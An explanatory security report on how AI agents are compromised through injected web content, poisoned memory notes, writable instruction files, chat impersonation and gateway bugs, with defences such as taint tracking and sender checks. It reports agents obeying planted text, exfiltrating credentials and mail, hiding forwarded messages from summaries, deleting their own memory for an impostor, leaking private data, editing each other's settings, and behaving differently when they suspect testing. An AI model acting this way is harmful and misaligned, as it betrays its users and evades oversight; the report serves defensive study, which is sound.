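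The definition of success matters especially for a worker in a container. If the worker runs a command that tries to connect to the attacker's server, but the container has no outside network, one tester would record a success and another a failure. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security vendor PromptArmor, measures later outcomes, such as whether attackers steal data, deploy ransomware or make unauthorised changes during long office tasks. A test that checks only whether an agent obeys injected instructions would miss a reader that reports a false installation step.

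An attack's success may depend most on who appears to be giving the instructions. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs because the request seemed to come from its user. The reader's report carries less authority with the worker than a user's request but more than a strange web page. If the gateway delivers the report under the user role, the worker's failure rate could be far above 0.1%.

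Finally, a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and Anthropic concedes that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If suspicion makes a model more careful, its measured attack success rates will be too low. Opus 5 voiced it less often than its recent predecessors, so the distortion probably differs between models.

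### From one attempt to a hundred

Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and no attempt affects another. If an attacker makes 100 attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%, so the chance of at least one success is about 9.5%. After 1,000 attempts, it is about 63%.

Anthropic measured a success rate of only 5–6% for Opus 4.7 after 100 attempts. Rounding could explain this, since a true single-attempt rate of 0.055% would also appear as 0.1% and would grow to about 5.4% over 100 attempts. But the measured rates for other models are below the formula's predictions by more than rounding can explain. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.6 come from a test in which the model operated a graphical interface.

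| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula predicts | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula fails because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 is an extreme case. Shade made 2,800 attempts across 14 scenarios and succeeded in 0.54% of them, or about 15. All the successes were in one scenario, where about one attempt in 13 worked. If every scenario had been equally weak, attacks would have succeeded at least once in roughly nine of the 14.

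An owner whose setup resembles the weak scenario can expect a determined attacker to get through within a few dozen attempts, while the other scenarios each withstood 200 attempts, so the average of 0.54% describes neither kind. An attacker who learns from each failure can also push the measured figure the other way, above what the formula predicts, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than the first.

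### From a poisoned page to a command

An attack through the reader succeeds only if the reader's report carries the attack and the worker obeys it. In an invented example, an owner tests the two agents separately on the same 100 malicious pages. The reader carries the attack into its report for 20 of them. The owner then writes 100 reports by hand, each containing the attack from one page, and the worker obeys the attack in five of them. If the two events are independent, the chance that a malicious page leads to a command is 20% times 5%, or 1%.

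Suppose that ten of the pages are skilfully written, that the reader passes on all ten, and that the worker's five failures are all among them. The separate test results are still 20% and 5%, but five pages in 100 now lead to a command, five times the estimate. Those two results are consistent with any combined rate from 0% to 5%. The second factor should be the worker's failure rate on the reports that the reader actually passes on, which the owner can measure only by running the two agents together.

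The two agents' failures are probably positively correlated. A plausible installation step can fool both agents, and an attacker who can practise will keep the pages that get past both. If the agents run on the same model, they also share its weaknesses. Using two different models should help, though the 1,130 attacks in the Gray Swan set were chosen because they work across models. For some attacks, the correlation would be negative. A page full of blatant commands might fool a weak reader but leave traces in its report that alert the worker.

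Opus 4.7's 0.1% rate leaves out attacks that the reader agent passes on without obeying. The worst error would therefore be to use that rate for both agents and multiply, which gives one in a million. If otherwise correct release notes contain a believable false step, the chance that the reader passes it on could be close to 100%, and only the worker agent's judgement could then stop the attack.

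### The test an owner would want

None of these rates comes from current models running as a reader and a worker in separate containers, with the real tools, mounts and message routes. Paul and Nandy tested a whole pipeline with old models, and Anthropic's injection rates for current models cover only single agents. The Opus 5 system card touches on the handoff between agents. Anthropic had another Claude model review a draft of the card's alignment section, and the reviewer cited preliminary internal measurements suggesting that Opus 5 can pass on claims from subordinate agents without verifying them. Anthropic plans to add settings with subordinate agents to its future assessments.

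A useful test would repeatedly send the same malicious pages through both agents, with fresh containers for each run. The tester would record whether the report included the false step, whether the worker ran it, and whether the command did any damage, because a single overall success rate would not show at which stage attacks failed. The test would need many runs, since even after 300 independent runs without a successful attack, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 1%.

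## How do shared files and stored memory carry an attack?

In the running example, the gateway labels each message with its sender. A file that one agent writes and another reads works like a message without that label. The operating system stores only the account that owns the file and the time it was last changed. In NanoClaw, containers run under one standard unprivileged account or under the host user's own account, so files from two different agents can have the same owner. The worker could not tell from the owner or the time that a paragraph in its workspace came from a stranger's blog post.

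Owners create these routes for ordinary reasons. The owner in the example might mount the workspace in the reader's container too so the reader can save long reports there. Several other routes remain even if the folders stay separate.

| Route | Who writes it | Who reads it later |
|---|---|---|
| Shared workspace | the worker, and the reader if the owner mounts it there | either agent, in any later session |
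| Forwarded attachments | the reader or a chat participant, through the gateway | the worker |
| Memory notes | each agent, for itself | the same agent's later sessions |
| Logs | the gateway, build tools, package installers | the worker, when something breaks |
| Instruction files | the owner, and the worker if the file is writable | the worker, at the start of every session |
| Build and editor settings | the worker | the owner's editor and other programs on the host |

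An attacker can use these files to cause three kinds of harm. A later agent may read planted text and act on it. An agent may rewrite its own standing instructions or another agent's. A trusted program outside the container may also act on a file written inside it, with no model involved in that step.

### Planted text in files, logs and notes

*APEX-Harm* (2026) tested agents in shared professional workspaces by planting instructions in files that seemed to belong to the task. In one category of test, these attacks succeeded 67% of the time against the model GLM 5.3 Flash. In one run, the agent read a note about archive access and wrote the project's passphrase to the shared folder. It also finished the user's task, so its output alone would not have alerted anyone.

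Logs can carry text from people who have no other access to the system. According to Eye Security's *Log Poisoning in OpenClaw* (2026), OpenClaw's gateway copied two fields from failed connection requests into its log without cleaning or shortening them. Anyone who could reach the gateway over the network could plant almost 15,000 characters in the log without logging in. OpenClaw's agent reads that log when its owner asks for help with a fault. In Eye Security's tests, the agent noticed the planted text and warned about it. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.13, which The Hacker News dates to 14 February 2026. An attacker who only writes web pages couldn't have used this flaw, but the worker has a similar weakness whenever it reads the output of a failed package installation, because the package's author may have written part of that output.

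An agent's notes can preserve an attack that the agent has already recognised. Walsh describes a case in *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*, published by his company, IronCore Labs, in August 2026. He had OpenClaw summarise a mailbox every hour with ChatGPT 5.4, and tried to make it forward private mail to an attacker. More than a dozen direct techniques failed. OpenClaw wrapped each email in markers that identified it as untrusted, and the agent told the user that several emails looked like injection attempts. But when the agent wrote its daily notes, it copied claims from those emails without the markers or the warnings.

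OpenClaw can also run a background job, called dreaming, that moves recurring facts from the daily notes to a long-term memory file. OpenClaw loads that file in every session, including unattended ones. Over several days, Walsh sent emails claiming that the attacker's address was the victim's second account. After the third email, the agent updated the long-term file itself, before the background job ran. Walsh could then send the agent instructions from that address. The agent changed its mail script to forward new messages to the attacker and stopped listing the attacker's emails in its summaries.

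Walsh tested only one product, and he could read the agent's logs while he refined the attack. He notes that a real attacker couldn't read the victim's logs but could largely make up for that by practising privately. He adds that the hourly summaries might have alerted the victim. When he played the victim, he deleted the suspicious emails, which felt sufficient but left the copied claims in the notes.

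Other tests also found that planted memories persist, at widely varying rates. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), the agents wrote a malicious rule into memory in 61.7% to 77.5% of trials, depending on the framework and model. Success rates in later sessions ranged from 30.8% to 92.5%. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), the complete attack changed the agent's actions in 3% to 66% of cases when the later request was close to the attacker's goal, but in at most 5% when it was not. The testers also planted memories through the public web interfaces of ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and succeeded in 24 of 25 tries on each. They had chosen attacks that already worked, so this shows that the problem exists in finished products but not how common it is.

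The risk from a poisoned note also depends on where it came from and how the agent reloads it. *MemPoison* (2026) found more corruption when the planted text came from another agent or a tool than when it came from the user, which is a concern for a worker that takes notes on the reader's reports. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found the agent Hermes much easier to poison than OpenClaw, partly because Hermes automatically loads its stored memory into every new session. Sharing memory widens the effect. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes work in which a poisoned private note moved into shared memory and then affected agents that had never encountered the original attack.

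### A page on Monday, a command on Tuesday

An attack through memory succeeds only if the agent saves the planted claim, finds it again and acts on it. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) calls these stages writing, retrieval and utilization. Each stage can look harmless, as the library upgrade example shows when it is spread over two days.

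On Monday, the owner asks the worker what the upgrade will involve but doesn't want it done yet. The worker asks the reader, which finds the attacker's blog post. This time the false setup step is a command that switches off the project's check for altered packages. The reader includes the command in its report, and the worker saves the whole list of steps in the workspace as a file of upgrade notes.

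The owner has already put the new version in the workspace, and on Tuesday asks the worker to install it. The gateway starts a new session without the reader or any web access, because the research is finished. The worker opens its notes, follows the list and runs the command. The next time someone installs a package, the project will accept it even if it has been altered.

Suppose that the gateway tracks taint carefully, but only for sessions and messages.

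| Event | What the gateway records |
|---|---|
| Monday: the reader fetches the post | the reader's session is tainted |
| Monday: the gateway delivers the report | the message and the worker's session are tainted |
| Monday: the worker saves its notes | nothing about the file |
| Monday: the session ends | the worker's taint label ends with it |
| Tuesday: a new session starts | the worker is clean |
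| Tuesday: the worker opens its notes | the worker is still clean, because it has read only a local file |
| Tuesday: the worker runs the command | a clean agent used its shell |

The gateway attached the label to the message, but the worker's file tool receives only a file name and some text, so the label is lost. A rule that forbids shell commands in any session that has received web content would block the command on Monday but allow it on Tuesday. An investigator would later find that the worker had followed its own notes.

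*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes a similar gap. In its example, an agent stores an outside document on the first day and copies from it into a report on the fourth. FIDES, an earlier system that tracks labels while an agent runs, misses the connection because its record of the source ended with the first session.

The simplest fix is to mark the whole workspace as tainted as soon as a tainted session writes to it. But every later session would then start tainted, and under the same rule the worker would never regain its shell. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) makes the same objection to treating all derived content as untrusted. The owner could review the changed files after each tainted session and then clear the mark, but that works only if the owner notices one bad line in a believable list.

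### When the file contains instructions

The worker had to choose to open its notes on Tuesday, but some files load automatically. *Bad Memory* (2026) distinguishes files that a coding agent loads at the start of every session from those it opens only when a task seems to need them. An attacker gains more by changing a file that loads every session, because the planted text always reaches the model and arrives as project guidance that the model is supposed to follow.

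In *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?*, Zenity Labs researchers installed OpenClaw with GPT-5.2 on a workstation and connected it to a company's Slack and Google accounts. They had it process a document with hidden instructions below ordinary business text. The agent added a chat connection to a bot that the researchers controlled, and from then on they could give the agent orders through a feature that OpenClaw officially supports.

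Through that connection, they made the agent edit SOUL.md, a file that describes its identity and limits. OpenClaw adds this file to every interaction. They also had the agent create a scheduled task on the host that changed SOUL.md again every two minutes, so that the agent would keep fetching new instructions from an outside address. Closing the chat connection no longer ended their control, and cleaning SOUL.md wouldn't have either, because the task would soon have changed it back.

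The worker in the example couldn't create that scheduled task, because its container has no access to the host's scheduler. It could still rewrite any instruction file the owner had left writable. Walsh's failures with ChatGPT 5.4 suggest that the opening step, in which the agent obeys a document, has become harder since Zenity's test. The attack is still realistic. MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, lists changes to an agent's configuration among the common techniques in its OpenClaw investigations.

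Such an attack is hard to clean up because one planted claim can lead to changes in several places. Walsh warns that deleting the false memories would not have repaired the mail script, which would have kept forwarding messages. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* also observes that once planted text has influenced shared files, editing the agent's memory no longer repairs all the damage.

One agent can change another's instructions too. In the 2025 Embrace The Red post *Cross-Agent Privilege Escalation*, security researcher Johann Rehberger considers a developer who uses GitHub Copilot and Claude Code on the same project. A prompt injection makes Copilot edit Claude Code's settings. When the developer next starts Claude Code, it loads those settings and runs the attacker's code. Claude Code could then change Copilot's settings. Rehberger reported this to Microsoft, which didn't consider it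 severe enough for an immediate fix.

Commenting on the post, Willison (2025) observed that sensible agents could no longer change their own settings, but that a second agent on the same system could change them. In *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, Kaplan (2026) found in March 2026 that Claude Code and Codex generally refused to weaken their own settings but would still weaken each other's. Both products let an administrator keep the important settings outside the workspace, but someone has to configure this for each agent. In the running example, the danger would arise if the owner opened the worker's project with their own coding assistant, which would run outside the container with the owner's full access.

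### Host programs that trust the workspace

The program that reads the planted file doesn't have to be an agent. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) reports the security company Pillar's findings on four coding tools: Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent could stay inside its sandbox and only had to write something that a trusted program outside would later run, load or treat as safe.

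This can happen because a code editor runs several jobs automatically when someone opens a project. It may look for the right version of a programming language, use the version control system to find changed files, and load the project's list of automated tasks. Files in the project control these jobs, and some of them can name a program to run. If a compromised worker edits one of those files, the owner's editor may start a program of the attacker's choice on the host, with the owner's permissions. The attack can work even if the container's isolation never failed and the worker stopped hours earlier.

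Developers have long accepted project settings that run programs, on the assumption that a colleague wrote and reviewed those settings. Cohen and colleagues argue that this assumption no longer holds with agents. The researchers also found weaknesses in the sandboxes and approval rules. For example, one rule allowed a command because of its name, even though its arguments could make it do harm.

The vendors had fixed five of the seven findings in the series by publication. Google accepted the two in Antigravity as valid but downgraded them as difficult to exploit. Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handoff, but the vendors' fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real. Each fix covers one route, and any other program that acts on instructions in project files could create another. Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend that helper programs run under the same limits as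 the agent where possible, and that a person approve any change to a file that can start a program. For the owner in the example, the first recommendation could mean building and testing the worker's project in a container as well.

### What separate folders, read-only mounts and the inbox check leave open

Pillar Security's *Cross-Agent / Inter-Agent Abuse* recommends giving each agent a separate workspace and restricting the files that agents pass to one another. These measures prevent the reader from placing a file directly in the worker's project. They would not have stopped the attack in the two-day example, because the worker wrote and read the note in its own folder.

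NanoClaw's sessions have the same weakness, since all sessions of one agent group share a writable folder that includes their memory. Giving every session an empty folder would stop planted notes from persisting, but it would also take away the project the worker is supposed to maintain. It would be more practical to divide the work by task. The owner could have one worker group research upgrades and another carry them out, each with its own files and memory, but would then have to decide what to copy between them.

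Read-only mounts protect an agent's configuration even when the rest of its workspace is writable. NanoClaw mounts the container's configuration and the assembled instruction file as read-only, so a compromised agent can't grant itself more access by editing them. The agent can still write to its memory folder and to a file called instructions.prepend.md, so planted text can persist in either. An owner who doesn't need the agent to edit its own instructions could write-protect instructions.prepend.md as well.

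File protections can also miss a file that doesn't exist yet. CVE Reports' *The Call is Coming from Inside the Sandbox* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, which failed to protect one of its settings files if the file was absent when the sandbox started. Code inside the sandbox could create the file, and the next session would run the attacker's commands on the host. Protecting the whole settings folder would close this gap.

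Forwarded attachments create a different problem, because a host program writes them into a folder that the agent controls. In NanoClaw, that folder is the receiving agent's inbox, and the attachments can include files from other agents. A compromised agent could replace the inbox with a symbolic link, a file system entry that points to another location. Programs normally follow such links, so the host program, which isn't confined to the container, would save the next attachment in that location, perhaps among the owner's private files.

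NanoClaw checks for this before each write. It confirms that the inbox and the message's folder are real folders, works out where the final path leads, and refuses any location outside the session's folder. It then creates the file in a mode that fails if the name is already taken, so a link planted under the expected file name can't redirect the write.

The check controls where an attachment is saved, but not what it contains. If the reader forwards the attacker's document to the worker, NanoClaw saves it in the correct place with the attacker's text intact. The check also covers only NanoClaw's writes to the inbox. If the owner adds a backup script or another program that works in the agent's folders, that program needs its own protection against links.

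### Labels that follow a file, and notes with fixed fields

A taint label can last until Tuesday only if the system stores it somewhere the agent can't edit. *Ghost in the Agent* proposes NeuroTaint, a tool that saves labels along with stored content and restores them when an agent retrieves it. On a benchmark of 400 scenarios that Cai and colleagues built themselves, 92.1% of the flows it reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones. But NeuroTaint examines logs after the agent has run, so it could help the owner trace the cause of Tuesday's command but couldn't prevent it.

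*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tries to block such actions before they happen. They point out that a digital signature on each note is not enough, because it shows only who wrote the note. The worker really did write Monday's list, so its signature would be valid. MemLineage also records which earlier entries influenced each new one and weights each influence from 0 to 1 by strength. A note counts as untrusted if a chain of links connects it to an outside source and every link is stronger than a set threshold. The system refuses sensitive actions based on an untrusted note.

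The threshold is hard to choose. In one test, Ouyang and Hou assumed that the estimated weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewriting, which gives the first five links weights of about 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the untrusted label lasts through four rewritings and disappears at the fifth. A threshold of 0.1 would keep the label at that point, but would probably also label many notes that owe little to any outside page as untrusted. An attacker who can get the worker to rewrite its notes often enough might be able to remove the label under any threshold above zero.

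*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* describes a design in which the platform, rather than the model, records each memory's source and trust level, so influence doesn't have to be estimated from the text. A claim receives no more authority than its least trusted source, and high-risk actions need a claim that the user has confirmed. In tests with memories written by the model Qwen2.5-14B, attacks succeeded in 93% of artificial cases without a defence and in none with this one. That result depends on correct source and risk labels. The system also has to link each action to the memories behind it, which it does by matching values such as web addresses, file names and accounts. This works better for payments and emails than for shell commands, which may contain no such value.

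Another control limits what a note can contain. The worker might save only the library's name, its new version number and whether the upgrade breaks old code. A version field that accepts only digits and dots can't hold a command, although the attacker could still supply a false version. If the owner adds a free-text field for setup steps, the attacker could plant a command there. *MemPoison* offers modest support for this approach. Memory systems that stored separate facts resisted planted text better than systems that kept whole passages, but none of the ten agents tested reduced the corruption to a negligible level.

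A fixed format also doesn't make its contents trustworthy. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent save summaries in a fixed format but still treats them as untrusted. A value can reach a sensitive tool only if the user typed it or if that exact value was confirmed at a checkpoint, which shows the value's source and the user's original request. The paper includes a computer-checked proof of this property. It also reports no successful attacks in tests on Trojan Hippo, a benchmark for memory attacks, even when language models made the decisions at the checkpoint.

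The proof does not cover whether the decision at the checkpoint is correct. On Tuesday, the owner would see the setup command and its source, and might still approve it because it looks like a normal part of the upgrade. PerMIT ties that approval to the exact text and tool, but not to a task or a period of time, so the worker could run the same command again in any later session without asking.

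## What does access to chat channels add to the danger?

The owner in the running example instructs both agents through a messaging app, and the gateway carries messages in both directions. Anyone else who can message the bot can put text into an agent's context window without waiting for a search to return a planted page, and can use the replies to refine the next attempt. A hijacked agent can use the same chats to leak what it has read or to write to people under its owner's name. An agent that talks to strangers already has two parts of Willison's trifecta, untrusted content and external communication, and access to private data completes it.

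### How a message gets past the gateway

NanoClaw uses ordinary code on the host to decide whether to deliver a message, so a sender can't persuade a model to make an exception. Suppose the owner connects the worker to a group chat for the project's contributors, and a newcomer posts a message that mentions the bot. According to NanoClaw's *Entity model* and security documentation, the gateway makes four checks.

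- It checks that the chat is registered. If the bot has never received a message from this chat, the gateway asks an administrator whether to connect it, and no agent sees the message in the meantime. After a refusal, the gateway silently drops everything from that chat.
- It looks up the sender's account. Owners, administrators and members of the worker's agent group may proceed, and the chat's policy for unknown senders decides what happens to anyone else.
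- It checks the link between the chat and the worker, which the owner can restrict to known senders even in a chat that is open to everyone.
- It inspects commands that begin with a slash. It drops those that would change the host's own state, such as /login and /config. It accepts others, such as /clear, which wipes the agent's context, only from an owner or administrator.

NanoClaw's *Hardening* sets out three policies for unknown senders.

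| Policy | What happens to a stranger's message | What the stranger gains |
|---|---|---|
| strict | the gateway drops it and records it in a log | nothing |
| request_approval | the gateway holds it back and asks an owner or administrator | after approval, membership of the agent group and delivery of the original message |
| public | the agent receives it, unless the link requires known senders | access to the agent |

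NanoClaw has since added a fourth policy, decline_notify, which politely declines private messages from strangers. In groups it works like strict. Newly registered chats get request_approval unless the software for that chat service sets another policy. This is a sensible default, but an owner who approves one question from a newcomer makes that person a member, and their later messages will pass the same check.

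The command check covers only fixed commands. If a stranger in a public chat types /clear, the check blocks it, but a request in plain words to delete the agent's notes goes to the model. The check also depends on correct code and installation. NanoClaw accepts administrator commands from everyone if the owner hasn't installed its permissions module. IT-Huset's *Phase 3* lists a fix in OpenClaw version 2026.3.12 for a flaw that let non-owners who could talk to the agent use the owner's /config and /debug commands.

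### Why a rejected message must stay out of the context

In a busy group, an agent usually responds only when someone mentions it. NanoClaw can either drop the other messages or save them in the agent's session without starting the agent. The agent can then read the saved messages the next time someone mentions it.

Saving messages as background could undo the sender check. Suppose the newcomer writes that the library upgrade needs an extra setup command, and the gateway rejects the message. The owner then tells the worker to go ahead with the upgrade as discussed. If the gateway had saved the rejected message as background, the worker would see the false step next to a genuine request from its owner and could run the command. NanoClaw therefore never saves a message as background if its sender failed the check.

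This rule doesn't cover senders who pass the check. In a public chat with accumulation switched on and no restriction to known senders, anyone can add to the agent's context without mentioning the agent. A member can also bring in a stranger's text by quoting it. OpenClaw warns in its documentation that its lists of allowed senders mainly control who can trigger the agent. Quoted replies and thread history still reach the model mostly as received, although some channels filter them by sender. The agent may therefore still read messages from someone its owner has blocked with such a list.

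### When the model has to judge who is speaking

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened when agents had to make such judgements themselves. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to break six OpenClaw agents. Four ran on Kimi K2.5, an open model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account, an unrestricted shell and permission to edit its own instructions. The agents talked to their owners, the researchers and one another mainly on Discord, a group chat service.

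The set-up did not follow OpenClaw's security advice that its agents aren't meant for several users and that untrusted people should have no direct access to the agents' channels. Shapira and colleagues were looking for single counterexamples and did not record every failed attempt, so their cases are evidence of what can go wrong in a permissive, home-made system but can't be used to estimate failure rates.

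In the spoofing case, a researcher changed their Discord display name to Chris, the name of the owner of an agent called Ash. They first tried this in a channel where Ash had already turned down their requests. Ash detected that the account's permanent ID hadn't changed, and refused again. The researcher then opened a private channel under the same name. Ash had no access to the earlier conversation there and accepted the display name as proof of identity. On the impostor's orders, it deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The impostor was also able to rename Ash and reassign administrative access. Several other researchers had tried to impersonate the owner before this attempt worked.

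Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions. That would help, but the model would still have to compare the IDs correctly every time. NanoClaw's gateway identifies users by account ID, so it makes the comparison itself, and a private message from an unknown account would normally need approval first. But if an administrator had admitted the impostor as an ordinary member, the gateway would not stop the model from believing their claim to be the owner. Any right reserved for the owner therefore needs a check in code, like the one for slash commands.

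### A constitution that an outsider could edit

In another case, a researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to it in its memory, but the document stayed on GitHub, where the researcher could change it at any time. The researcher later added invented holidays with special rules. On one of them, Ash was supposed to try to get other agents to shut down.

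When the researcher reminded Ash to read and follow the constitution, the agent refused about half the time. The researcher then reworded the rule, sometimes using Ash's reasons for refusing, and Ash eventually complied in every case. It sent manipulative emails to another agent and removed people from the server, including members of the research team. It also gave the link to a third agent unprompted. Shapira and colleagues wrote in the February preprint that Ash readily complied with the holidays, and added the refusals in a later version. The correction makes the agent look more cautious, but refusing only delayed an attacker who could keep trying.

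The attack also gets around a review of the agent's memory. An owner who inspected Ash's notes on the first day would have found a link to a harmless document, and the notes would have looked the same after the document changed. In the running example, the worker might save a link to an online upgrade guide instead of the steps. The owner could check the guide on Monday, and its author could change it before Tuesday. Saving a copy of the approved text would prevent that, but the worker would then miss genuine corrections.

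### An attack that the agent refused

Shapira and colleagues also report attacks that failed. One researcher asked an agent to publish a false system announcement on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The announcement contained encoded instructions for any agent that read it to send its identifier to an outside address and spread a false warning about a data wipe. The agent decoded the text, recognised the attack and refused to post the announcement. It also refused when the researcher put similar instructions in an image.

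The same researcher then tried to obtain forbidden technical content with false settings, tags that claimed special authority, and role-play. The agent rejected more than 14 variations on the tags and role-play. These variations tested whether fake authority could get the model to ignore its restrictions. Only the earlier attempts tested whether the agent would spread an attack to other agents.

The refused attacks were obvious, with coded text and fake system messages, while the constitution looked like a shared project that developed over several conversations. Walsh had a similar experience with OpenClaw's email, where direct injections failed but repeated plausible claims succeeded. There were too few trials to establish that plausibility was the cause, but resisting obvious attacks isn't evidence that an agent is safe against a patient attacker.

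### What a hijacked agent can send

An agent that can answer messages can leak data without a general internet connection, through an ordinary reply to someone who has no right to the data. In one of Shapira and colleagues' tests, an agent called Jarvis managed a mailbox that contained its fictional owner's social security number. Jarvis refused a direct request for the number. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it with the number, bank account and medical details unredacted. In another test, the same researcher complained to another agent, Ash, about an email that a system error had lost, and claimed that time was running out. Ash listed 124 emails, then handed over the contents of nine that had nothing to do with the researcher.

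The NanoClaw project states that a compromised agent can message anyone on its list of destinations and leak one conversation into another chat it legitimately serves. Sessions in the same agent group can also retrieve each other's transcripts. If the owner's private chat and the contributors' chat both connect to the worker's group, an attack in the contributors' chat can expose what the owner wrote in the private one. The project therefore advises owners not to let chats with different audiences share files or memory.

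Access to chat channels can give an attacker a way to read stolen data. An attacker who has only planted a web page can't read a password that the agent posts in a private chat with its owner. But the attacker could read it if they also belonged to the contributors' chat and the agent posted it there, or if the agent could email it to strangers.

An attacker can impersonate someone without reading anything. After the main two-week study, Shapira posed as Ash's owner and told Ash that a named person was trying to harm the owner and others. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list and beyond, and tried to post it on Moltbook. Within minutes, recipients were asking Shapira about it. In the running example, a hijacked worker could recommend a malicious package to the contributors, who would have good reason to trust an assistant that maintains the project.

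Restricting destinations reduces both risks. The reader in the example only needs to send reports to the worker, so the owner could remove its access to the chats without losing much. The worker has to report to someone, but it could report privately to the owner instead of posting to the whole group. NanoClaw can also hold messages between agents until a person approves them.

### ClawJacked, an attack that needed no model

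A web page can also take control of an agent without a model reading the page. Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (26 February 2026) describes such a flaw, which the company named ClawJacked. By default, OpenClaw's gateway accepted connections only from localhost, the address a computer uses to reach itself. It gave those connections extra trust because they normally came from the owner's apps.

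However, the owner's browser runs on the same computer. If the owner visited a malicious site, a script on the page could open a WebSocket, a two-way connection, to the gateway. Browsers restrict many cross-site requests, but they don't block WebSocket connections to localhost. The script could then guess the gateway's password, because the gateway neither limited nor logged failed attempts from localhost. After a correct guess, the gateway registered the script as a trusted device without asking the owner. The attacker could then read settings and logs, give the agent orders and run commands on connected devices.

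Oasis Security's test script made hundreds of guesses per second. At 300 per second, the script would try 100,000 common passwords in less than six minutes, but would need about 300 years to try every combination of eight lowercase letters and digits. GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026) rates the flaw 7.5 out of 10 for severity and calls it serious but conditional, because an attack works only if the gateway uses a password, the owner opens the page and a guess succeeds. OpenClaw's developers fixed the flaw in version 2026.2.25, released within 24 hours of the report.

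This attack exploited a bug in the gateway, which the threat model assumes works correctly. The attacker needed only a web page, like the attacker in the running example. The attack didn't rely on a model mistaking data for instructions, although Infosecurity Magazine's *ClawJacked Bug Enables Covert AI Agent Hijacking* calls it an indirect prompt injection. A more resistant model would not have prevented the break-in. Sender policies wouldn't have helped either, because the script connected to the gateway's control interface and not to a chat. The owner has to guard against such bugs separately, by installing updates promptly and using a long random login token.

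### A verified sender can still deliver an attack

Authentication establishes which account or program sent a message, but not whether the right person is using the account. In another of Shapira and colleagues' cases, a researcher emailed two agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over his Discord account. The claim was false, and both agents rejected it. But they checked it by sending a question to the Discord account, and an impostor using that account would also have answered. They then treated each other's agreement as further support, although both relied on the same account.

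Even when the right person sends a message, its content may come from someone else. A friend whom the gateway has correctly identified may forward a document without noticing the instructions planted in it. A digital signature on the reader's report has the same limitation as one on a stored note. It would only guarantee that the worker receives the report exactly as the reader wrote it, including the attacker's false setup step.

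*Agent-to-Agent Communications*, which documents a household system of ten OpenClaw agents, shows how authentication helps. A restricted agent had once asked the main agent to fetch the owner's private email, and the main agent did so, giving it access that only the owner should have had. To address this, the operator limited the commands and tools that restricted agents could use. OpenClaw also attached a sender record that the agents couldn't forge to each message between them, and the operator told the main agent to treat these messages as requests from family members, not the owner.

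The operator reports that the system passed every test, but in the three tests of harmful requests to the main agent, the restricted agent refused to pass the request on. Those tests therefore provide little evidence about whether the main agent would have used the sender record correctly. The operator also considers the remaining risk low, partly because the sender record can't be forged. That is reasonable when a family member asks for private email, but if a stranger's web page shaped the family agent's request, the record would still name the family agent and not show the page's influence.

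Netclaw's *Security Architecture* describes a design that separately records, for every incoming message, who sent it, whether the connection verifies the sender's identity, where the content came from and who can see the channel. The reader's report would then be recorded as a verified message from the reader with content from the public web. Ordinary code could refuse to let that content authorise a command, however trustworthy the reader was.

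The content's origin is the hardest of these to record. The gateway can label a file that arrives as an attachment, but text the owner copies from a web page and pastes into the chat looks the same as the owner's words. Anthropic's researcher relied on this when tricking an employee into pasting a prompt into Claude Code.

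## What does a container stop, and what does it leave open?

Suppose the worker has followed the false setup step and the attacker's program is now running in its container. The attack no longer depends on fooling a model. The program can look for a way onto the host, search accessible files, use the worker's credentials and send data to the attacker. How much of this succeeds depends on the container's settings.

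An owner might try to stop such a program earlier by filtering the worker's commands. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's red team, argues against relying on this. A filter can inspect the command that the model requests, but it has no control over other programs that the command starts. Limits set by the operating system apply to every process in the container, however it started.

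### The layers around a process

Linux isolates a container by giving its processes separate views of the file system, the running programs and the network. The attacker's program can't open the owner's documents because they aren't in its view of the file system. But the container shares the host's kernel, and the program sends that kernel a request, known as a system call, whenever it opens a file or sends data. A flaw in how the kernel handles one of those calls could let the program escape.

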